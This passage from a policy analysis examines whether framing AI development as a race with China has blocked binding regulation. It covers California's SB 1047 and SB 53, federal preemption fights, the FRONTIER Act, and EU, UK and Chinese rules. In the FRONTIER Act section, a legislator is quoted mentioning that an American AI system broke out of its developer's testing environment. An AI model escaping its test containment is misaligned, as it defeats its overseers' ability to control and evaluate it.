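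That fits the interest explanation, but self-interest is expected in a lobbying submission, and a sincere believer in the race could have made the same requests. A company would show more conviction if it cited the race to demand an expensive duty on itself. OpenAI was not alone in appealing to competition. In comments to the same consultation, which Abiri quotes, Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition".

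### One race, two chip policies

People on both sides of the debate over export controls use the race framing. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Amodei said at an event that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, disagreed. She accepted controls on the most advanced chips but saw an opportunity to get AI built on American technology "out into the world". The Trump administration was by then planning to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue.

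The two sides of the debate over selling chips to China define winning the AI race differently. If winning means building AGI first, the United States should keep chips from China, but if it means having the world run on American technology, selling chips is part of winning. David Sacks preferred having Chinese AI systems run on American chips to having China learn to make its own. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, opposed stronger export controls. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change of policy partly to companies that had reached the limit of what they could earn under the controls. It adds that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

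Commercial interest predicts most of these positions. But Tarun Chhabra, who testified for Anthropic in favour of export controls, didn't get that view from his employer, since Transformer credits him and others with developing the controls earlier, in government. The controls of October 2022 also cost American chipmakers sales. In that case race framing went together with binding law that a rich industry disliked, which counts against the view that the framing is only a cover for what business wants.

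Two governments that both believed in the race adopted nearly opposite chip policies, which makes it harder to argue that the race framing closes off options. The framing can't explain why their policies differed, but it seems to determine which reasons count, since supporters and opponents of a chip ban both have to show that their policy helps America win.

Supporters of some safety rules can also argue that their proposals help win the race, as Aschenbrenner did when he demanded tighter security at AI laboratories. An agreement with China to slow down is much harder to defend this way because it gives up the aim of winning. The race framing therefore probably hinders agreements and caps the most, and security standards and accident reports the least. Senator Ted Cruz drew no such distinctions at the Axios event, where he argued that beating China must come before efforts to regulate AI.

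### From words to decisions

Suppose a researcher found that senators who often mention China vote against AI rules twice as often as other senators. The race argument might have persuaded them. They might have already opposed regulation and picked the argument that sounded best. Or the same companies might have given them both the argument and the reasons to vote no. All three explanations would produce the same result. If every senator mentioned China, the researcher would have no one to compare them with.

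Coders also have to decide what counts as the race argument. Vice President Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned in the speech that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies. One coder might read the two statements together as a claim that regulation helps China, while another might see a complaint about regulation and a separate warning about espionage. Word counts are cruder still, because they don't distinguish articles that say there is an arms race from articles that deny it.

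Lobbying records contain even less of the argument than speeches do, because American disclosure forms list the bills and subjects that lobbyists worked on, not what they said about them. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, cites a count by the campaign group Public Citizen that more than 3,500 federal lobbyists, about a quarter of the total, worked on AI in 2025. The foundation believes that hawks and technology companies don't need to conspire, because they often want the same thing.

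Some existing data could support a better test. Lambach and colleagues coded both how each government sees the world and which measures it proposes, so they could check whether documents with a confrontational outlook contain fewer binding rules. That would still show only a correlation, and the drafting records of a single bill would come closer to showing a cause.

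## US laws fought over in the name of the race

Since 2024, American politicians have warned about China in fights over AI laws, and those who gave the warnings have won some fights and lost others. Lawmakers often keep a bill's drafting records private, but the public can usually see who warned about China, what reasons the decision-makers gave and what happened to the bill.

### The veto of SB 1047

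California's SB 1047 covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, pay for yearly outside audits and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction. It would also have imposed a form of liability on developers, as Gluck explains in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024).

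The California State Assembly passed SB 1047 in August 2024 by 41 votes to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Andreessen Horowitz's website about China was part of a broad campaign against the bill. OpenAI opposed it, and the Chamber of Commerce urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, released an AI-generated rock song with the line "veto the chains that hold us down", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). More than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainment figures signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill.

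The governor vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. It also set strict standards for a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model for something risky. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

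He didn't mention China. He also rejected the view that California has no role in regulating the technology's national security implications, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. His only appeal to competition was about California's own industry. He pointed out that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned that the bill might curtail innovation.

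Governor Newsom gave the campaign the decision it wanted but didn't repeat its warning about China. That fits the interest explanation best. He may still have found the warning persuasive in private, and he had reason to leave it out, since governors aren't responsible for foreign policy.

The fear of losing companies to other states is another external constraint claim, like the fear that capital will move to a low-tax neighbour. But SB 1047 would have applied to any developer that did business in California, wherever its offices were, so a company could have escaped the law only by giving up its Californian customers.

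### What changed in SB 53

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, returned in 2025 with SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and hold back unsafe models | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
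| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in danger |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |

Both bills protected whistleblowers. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains that the state attorney general can seek civil penalties from developers that break SB 53. The law is therefore binding, even though it requires much less than the other bill. It took effect in January 2026.

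SB 53 still singles out the largest models, much as SB 1047 did. This was Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047, so that complaint can't fully explain his veto. In fairness to him, it is easier to justify using size alone to decide which developers must publish a plan than to decide which must prevent catastrophes.

The coalition changed more. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group favoured transparency, and in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), Li and her colleagues describe the new law as a step towards "trust but verify". Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only cautious support, endorsed SB 53.

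Newsom now used California's lead in AI as an argument for regulation. His office announced the law with the same figure he had cited when he rejected a bill a year earlier, that California had 32 of the 50 leading AI companies. His office also blamed the federal government for failing to pass a sensible AI policy. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) encouraged the legislature to align California's rules with any future federal standards while keeping SB 53's level of protection.

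Opponents of state laws were still warning about China. In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook ads about the AI race. Transformer quotes the group's head as saying that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". The bill with demanding duties failed, but the milder one became law. If the race framing made every binding rule look impossible, it should have hurt both bills about equally.

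Both rival explanations predict that result. A country under competitive pressure should resist the rules that cause the most delay, and companies should resist the rules that cost them the most. Most of the duties in SB 1047 that would have slowed developers down were also expensive, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Liability is a partial exception, because it can cost a developer a lot of money without delaying a release. Wiener left SB 1047's liability rule out of SB 53, which fits the explanation based on company interests slightly better, though a developer that fears lawsuits may also hold a model back.

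### Congress and the ten-year moratorium

Congress came close to blocking most state laws that regulate AI. On May 22, 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, had held a hearing two weeks earlier titled "Winning the AI Race".

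The strongest resistance came from Cruz's own party. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the moratorium. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the House bill, said she hadn't known about the provision and would have opposed it because it violated states' rights. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to keep state laws that protect children online and stop companies from using AI to copy musicians' voices. She negotiated a five-year version with exemptions, but then decided the exemptions were too weak and proposed removing the whole provision.

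On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The margin overstates senators' opposition to the idea, because Cruz voted for removal after his deal with Blackburn collapsed. The vote placed no new duty on any developer.

Even so, it was a serious defeat for the race argument. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress, large technology companies had lobbied for the moratorium, and the White House published "Winning the Race" three weeks later. The Republicans who resisted generally didn't deny that there was a race. A senator could accept all the claims about China and still see no connection to a law against cloning a country singer's voice.

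### The executive order and the states

Supporters of preempting state AI laws tried again in the autumn through the annual defence bill, and failed again. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, in which he threatened to sue states over their AI laws and withhold broadband money. The order assigned the lawsuits to a new AI Litigation Task Force created solely for that purpose.

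But a president can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this objection within days of the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. By late November, Congress had not enacted any of this.

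Trump's order evidently didn't deter New York or Illinois from regulating. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order. She had negotiated changes that brought the bill close to SB 53, but New York gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office to oversee them. The law takes effect in January 2027. By June 2026, federal legislators were counting Illinois's SB 315 as a third state law on frontier safety.

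Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, also signed a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it, saying it risked "creating a fragmented regulatory environment". CCIA also argues that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. More than 90% of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. These arguments are about cost and do not depend on competition with China.

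If the interest explanation is right, companies should win about as often when they don't mention China. In Connecticut they argued mainly that fragmented rules are a burden, and they lost. But one defeat is weak evidence, and CCIA also appeals to American leadership in AI when it discusses federal policy.

Colorado is a better example of successful pressure. Its 2024 AI Act regulated systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or other important services. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued to stop it. Before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026 that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the legislature had already delayed it, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a retreat that was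 already under way. The original law also had little to do with who builds the most powerful AI.

The clearest case of White House influence is in Utah, where a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed an AI transparency bill, HB 286. It covered models above the same 10²⁶ threshold and would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state Senate.

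HB 286 seems unlikely to have endangered the United States' lead. California already required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, so the same duties in Utah would hardly have slowed them. Utah would have added a child protection plan for popular chatbots and a right for whistleblowers to sue. The White House was more likely trying to prevent another state law from complicating its campaign for a single national standard.

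Fiefia's voters don't seem to have minded the bill. In June he beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, although voters may have chosen him for other reasons. He plans to reintroduce the bill next session.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June 2026 they published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. On July 23 they introduced its rules for the most advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

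The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the bill's three tiers of developers. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Developer | Who counts | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
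| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, have a yearly independent audit and register with the government |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed outside organization to assess safety measures continuously |

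Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order only after finding that the danger still exists.

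A 90-day suspension is a large part of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average. But the order would apply to one developer's model, and the other American companies could carry on, so it would put the national lead at much less risk than that developer's business.

The sponsors defended these duties in the language of the race. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte says the bill will keep the United States "the global leader in AI". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, says innovation and guardrails are both necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries". She also mentions that an American AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

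This counts against the strong version of the framing theory, which predicts that people who accept the race will stop considering binding rules. These legislators accepted it and still proposed a power to halt AI development. The House sent their bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no further action through September. By November the bill had 11 co-sponsors but had not been voted on, and it will expire when the current Congress ends in early January.

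Perceived political feasibility did influence at least one sponsor. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill "not perfect" but said Congress needed one that could "actually pass" and get the president's signature.

### A ceiling or a floor

Much of the opposition to the federal proposal came from people who wanted stricter regulation. The June draft would have barred states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years and replaced the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Trahan's office called this "federalizing" the laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper also thought the wording could preempt all three (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

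Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state before the draft came out. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but still opposed it because of preemption. So did 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, who warned that companies would use the provision to get state laws struck down in court.

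The July bill narrowed preemption to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It would have left states free to regulate how people use AI and to protect children, but not to add new duties on those three subjects, which the state frontier laws mostly deal with.

On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan proposed turning this ceiling into a floor. If, hypothetically, Congress gave developers ten days to report an incident, while one state gave them three and another gave them 20, a ceiling would make both states accept the federal ten days. A floor would override only the 20-day rule and leave the stricter three-day rule in force.

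Reporting deadlines are easy to compare, but other rules aren't. One state might require a stricter audit every two years and another a weaker audit every year, and a court would have to decide which protects people more. A federal floor also gives companies less of what they want, since the strictest state could still set the standard for everyone.

Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Politico reporting summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to build more advanced ones. She hadn't published its full text by the end of November.

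### Trump's slogan and the midterms

Trump summed up the race argument on September 14, 2026, when he posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In the same post, which RedState's *Trump* (2026) reproduces, he claimed that the United States was leading China and would continue to, that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

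If he were rejecting rules mainly because he feared losing the race, a comfortable lead should make them easier to accept, though he may think regulation would erase the lead.

Trump also dismissed the danger itself. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". In the game between two states, this view puts b, the domestic benefit of regulation, close to zero, so someone who holds it has little reason to regulate AI even without a rival. The article also points to another possible motive, since Trump had spent millions of dollars on shares in companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle.

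The Trump administration was willing to use its powers against an AI company. In June it blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds, and Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers. Losing a market does more immediate harm to a developer's business than having to publish a safety plan. Trump cited such powers as a reason no further regulation was needed.

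Two weeks after his post, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An audit takes a developer about the same time whether or not the law requires it, so the accord suggests that delay wasn't the administration's main objection to rules like those in the FRONTIER Act. But a company can abandon a voluntary audit when it becomes inconvenient.

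Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 in the November 3 midterms and took the Senate by 56 to 44, as Lau and colleagues report. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

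The exit poll doesn't show which way AI pushed those voters. Someone who wanted more data centres could have given the same answer as someone who feared a disaster, and the question combines frontier AI with complaints about electricity and land. Parties that hold the White House also usually lose seats in midterms. Still, the slogan didn't prevent losses for Trump's party, and voters approved restrictions on data centres after he had claimed that opposing the centres pleased only China.

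In August 2025, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Transformer reports that it raised over $100 million to back "pro-AI" candidates who wanted to speed up AI development and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two more super PACs to influence state politics.

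This money didn't keep advocates of regulation out of Congress. Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, won a House seat. But the Democratic victory doesn't prove that the money was wasted, because a super PAC can support friendly candidates in both parties.

### Why the states acted and Congress didn't

While the president and the industry were talking about the race more than ever, California, New York and Illinois adopted frontier safety laws and Congress adopted none. The race framing could explain this difference if it affects members of Congress more than state legislators. That is plausible, since Congress is responsible for national security and state legislators may feel that beating China is not their job.

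Congress was failing to pass comprehensive technology laws long before it worried about an AI race. It has debated a general privacy law for decades. In 2022 a House committee approved one by 53 votes to 2, but the bill went no further, partly because Californians objected that it would override their state's stronger law. The FRONTIER Act ran into the same objection, which might well have stopped it even without the race argument.

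Party control fits the record better. Democrats ran all three states with frontier safety laws, while Republicans ran Congress and the White House in 2025 and 2026. Yet Republicans on a Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent, and Republican Texas passed a narrower AI law in 2025. State Republicans were evidently willing to regulate AI, at least until a Republican White House told them not to. A letter from that White House would have had little influence on Democratic officials in California or New York.

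Congress also passed no frontier safety law in 2023 or 2024, when Democrats held the Senate and the White House but Republicans held the House. So Republican control of the whole government can't be the only obstacle.

Industry money explains the content of the laws better than it explains why the states and Congress have acted differently. The same companies lobby in both places, and many have their headquarters in California, where they should be strongest. They couldn't prevent SB 53 there, but it was much weaker than SB 1047. Hochul likewise cut back the RAISE Act before she signed it. Companies seem to have had more success in weakening laws than in stopping them.

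State laws are more likely than a federal one partly because there are 50 states and only one Congress, which has nothing to do with China. Suppose Congress and each state independently had a 5% chance of adopting a frontier safety law over some period. There would be a 92% chance that at least one state adopted one and a 46% chance that three or more did, but a 95% chance that Congress did not. The real calculation is more complicated because states copy each other, but three state laws and no federal one is roughly what to expect even if Congress is no more opposed to regulation than an average state.

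Passing a law is also harder in Congress than in a state legislature. A party that controls a state's legislature and governorship can usually pass laws without the other party's votes, but most federal bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Both chambers must also agree with the president or have the votes to override a veto.

These obstacles didn't stop Congress from working on laws to speed up construction. On November 20, 2026, the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a bill to speed up permits for projects on federal land, including data centres and renewable energy, according to Utah Public Radio's *Passionate debate in the House as bipartisan BAAJA bill takes a step* (2026). The House was debating it on December 1. Leaders of both parties also wanted the annual defence bill to tighten controls on chip sales to China, despite Nvidia's interest in selling there.

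Congress can evidently pass, or nearly pass, laws that help the United States build faster or slow its rival, as the race framing would predict. But the permit bill also appealed to members for other reasons. Representative Harriet Hageman of Wyoming, for example, defended it as a way to lower the cost of food, housing and electricity. Because the bill can please builders, clean energy companies and people worried about living costs, it can attract votes even without concern about China.

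The race framing hasn't made strict rules unthinkable in Congress either. In 2023 Blumenthal said a pause in AI development wouldn't happen, but in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans to push a bill that would require AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. These proposals show that some legislators will consider such options, but not that either could pass, since a single member can introduce a bill.

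The next Congress will make it a little easier to tell the explanations apart, because Democrats will control both chambers while Trump remains president. Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) that Fiefia, Butler and CCIA's Matt Schruers disagreed about preemption at a conference on December 1, but that none of them was confident of a comprehensive federal law soon. Fiefia and Butler didn't expect one within a year.

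If every Democrat supported a bill, it would still need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoed it and everyone voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including at least 11 Republican senators. The Constitution requires a president to send Congress his objections to a bill he vetoes, so Trump would have to put his on the record.

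## The European Union, the United Kingdom, China and talks between states

The European Union, Britain and China all trail the United States in frontier AI, and their leaders talk about catching up. If competition makes binding rules too great a disadvantage, governments that are behind should find them hardest to adopt. But the EU and China have imposed binding rules on AI developers. Britain hasn't, although the Labour Party promised such rules before it won the 2024 election.

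### The EU's AI Act and its postponements

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It wanted to set common rules for the EU's single market and protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Lawmakers later added duties for general-purpose models, and these drew the most argument about competition. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of such models follow codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties, but the EU agreed on binding duties the next month. Days later President Emmanuel Macron, whose country is home to the model developer Mistral, complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France still voted for the act, which came into force in August 2024.

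The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

A month after the act came into force, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published *The Future of European Competitiveness*, written at the Commission's request. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and criticized the extra duties the AI Act places on models above a computing threshold. He also blamed expensive energy, fragmented markets and weak investment for Europe's weak competitiveness, and he wanted Europe to invest an extra €750 billion to €800 billion a year.

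The Commission's language changed after that. At the Paris AI summit on February 11, 2025, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that "the AI race is far from being over". The same day, the Commission adopted a work programme that listed its proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. The directive would have helped people harmed by AI to sue, for example by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. The Commission said it was withdrawing the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement among lawmakers. Vice President Vance attacked European regulation in Paris that day, so some people suspected American pressure. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied it. Vance's speech can't have caused the withdrawal, because officials had already prepared it, though they knew Washington's views. Europeans can still seek compensation under a revised product liability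 law, which covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026.

The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan followed in April 2025. Most of it was about building infrastructure, including "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It also promised a help desk for companies trying to comply with the AI Act. A government that believes it is in a race can evidently respond by spending money and explaining its rules better.

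That summer, dozens of European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the act. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause and no grace period. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay after all, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its AI provisions came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The new dates in this table come from the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

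| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission powers to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
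| Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The Commission can therefore now enforce the rules for the most powerful models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. If that fails, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. These powers are only a few months old, and it is unclear how forcefully the Commission will use them.

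The Commission attributed the delay to late technical standards and to some countries not yet having named their regulators. Companies would have faced duties without knowing how to meet them. The European standards bodies had in fact missed their deadlines. The Commission also cited competitiveness, and expected the wider digital package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

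Fear of losing a race to build frontier AI explains the Omnibus poorly. The EU left in place the duties on general-purpose models, which Draghi had singled out and which someone with that fear would have relaxed first. It postponed duties on things like recruitment software and medical devices. These affect thousands of European firms, while the frontier duties fall on a handful of mostly American companies. The interests of European firms therefore explain the Omnibus better. But many European officials think the contest that matters for Europe is over *using* AI, in factories and hospitals, and in their view the high-risk rules are the ones that hold Europe back.

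### Britain's missing bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative plans, the new government said only that it would seek to establish the appropriate legislation. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would legislate within a year. He planned to turn companies' voluntary agreements on testing into legal duties and make Britain's AI Safety Institute, which does the testing, independent of ministers.

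The British government's planned AI bill did not appear. In January 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer published a plan for AI growth and promised to "take action to win the global race". The next month the Guardian reported, in *UK delays plans to regulate AI as ministers seek to align with Trump administration*, that Labour sources expected the bill no earlier than the summer and said ministers worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In public, the government said it was still committed to a law and was refining its proposals.

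By June, Kyle wanted a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, which had caused a long fight in the House of Lords. This change delayed the bill until at least the next session of Parliament. In October 2025, his successor, Liz Kendall, proposed "AI Growth Labs", where companies could try out products with some regulations relaxed. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 7, 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

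Ministers publicly gave reasons about getting the bill right, while the competitive reasons came from anonymous sources. Under the test suggested by Vivien Schmidt's distinction, the fear of competition looks sincere, because a government using it purely as an excuse would have mentioned it more often to voters. But the sources could have had their own motives for talking to a reporter.

British ministers seem to have felt more constrained by the United States than by China. They wanted American investment and good trade terms, and had some reason to worry. Britain and the United States signed a technology deal in September 2025, but the United States suspended it that December over unrelated trade disputes. Britain's position resembles that of a small country that fears losing capital if it raises taxes.

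Even so, the promised bill should have added little delay, because AI companies had already agreed to let the British government test their models and the bill would have required them to continue. It would presumably have applied to companies selling in Britain wherever their laboratories were, so they couldn't have escaped it by moving staff abroad. A company could still have released products later in Britain or built its next data centre elsewhere. Ministers could not know beforehand how likely that was, and they never introduced the bill.

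South Korea's government talks about a race as much as Britain's does, but it made a different choice and passed a binding law. It wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, places safety duties on developers of very large models. The law is mild, with maximum fines of 30 million won (about $20,000) and a grace period of at least a year before officials collect any.

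### China's rules, one service at a time

China has regulated AI through a series of narrow rules, each covering a kind of service that worried officials at the time. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, wrote most of them, alone or with other agencies.

| Rules on | In force | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | File details of any algorithm that could sway public opinion, and let users switch off personal recommendations |
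| "Deep synthesis", such as deepfakes | January 2023 | Check users' identities and label synthetic media that could mislead people |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Use lawful training data, prevent banned content and pass a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion |
| Labelling | September 2025 | Put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in its files |
| Human-like services | July 2026 | Make clear that users are talking to a machine, and protect them from harmful dependence on it |

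China's generative AI rules come closest to a licence. Before releasing a chatbot, a company tests it on a bank of questions. A technical standard from February 2024 calls for at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The first group of risks includes subverting the state. The chatbot has to refuse at least 95% of forbidden test questions but no more than 5% of harmless ones, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything. Regulators had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

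Officials weakened the draft of these rules considerably before adopting it. The April 2023 version would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, and to retrain a model within three months if it produced banned content. After companies and legal scholars objected, the final version required effective measures to improve accuracy instead of a guarantee, and exempted models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. This suggests that worries about falling behind led Chinese regulators, who were writing the rules a few months after ChatGPT had surprised them, to weaken the rules but not to abandon them.

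The rules on human-like services cover companion chatbots and similar products. A draft from December 2025 would have required chatbots to remind users to take a break after two hours, and a human to take over if a user talked about suicide. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, were disabling human-like custom agents before the final rules' deadline (*ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*).

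China's rules leave out most of what American supporters of frontier regulation want. They generally apply only once a company offers a service to the public, so a developer can train a model of any size and use it internally without filing anything under the generative AI rules. Companies don't have to publish plans for preventing catastrophes. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses the loss of human control over AI, but it is only guidance. The rules don't restrain the army or the Communist Party, and a large part of their purpose is censorship.

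### Why China has no general AI law

China's State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024 but left it off in 2025. Officials can claim that the narrower rules met the 2017 plan's goal of a first set of AI laws and regulations by 2025. An amendment in force since January 2026 made the Cybersecurity Law the first national law of its kind to mention AI. The amendment supports research and calls for better risk monitoring, but it does not create a system like the EU's.

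Officials have said little about why they dropped the general law. One likely reason is that agencies can write and revise their own rules in months, which is useful when the technology keeps changing. Another, according to Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), is that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel confident about the country's technology and loosen it when the economy is weak or China seems to be behind. A common saying in Chinese policy debates, that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity, is close to Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect AI.

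Chinese officials use a race argument at home, but mostly for purposes other than opposing regulation. In 2018 Xi Jinping described AI to the Politburo as a way to win the initiative in global technological competition. At another Politburo session on AI, in April 2025, he told his colleagues to recognize the gaps in China's technology and become self-reliant. According to the official summary, he also called for faster work on AI laws and for systems to warn of risks and respond to emergencies. He used competition to argue that the state should do more, including regulating AI. The summary is partly propaganda, but lower officials have to follow it.

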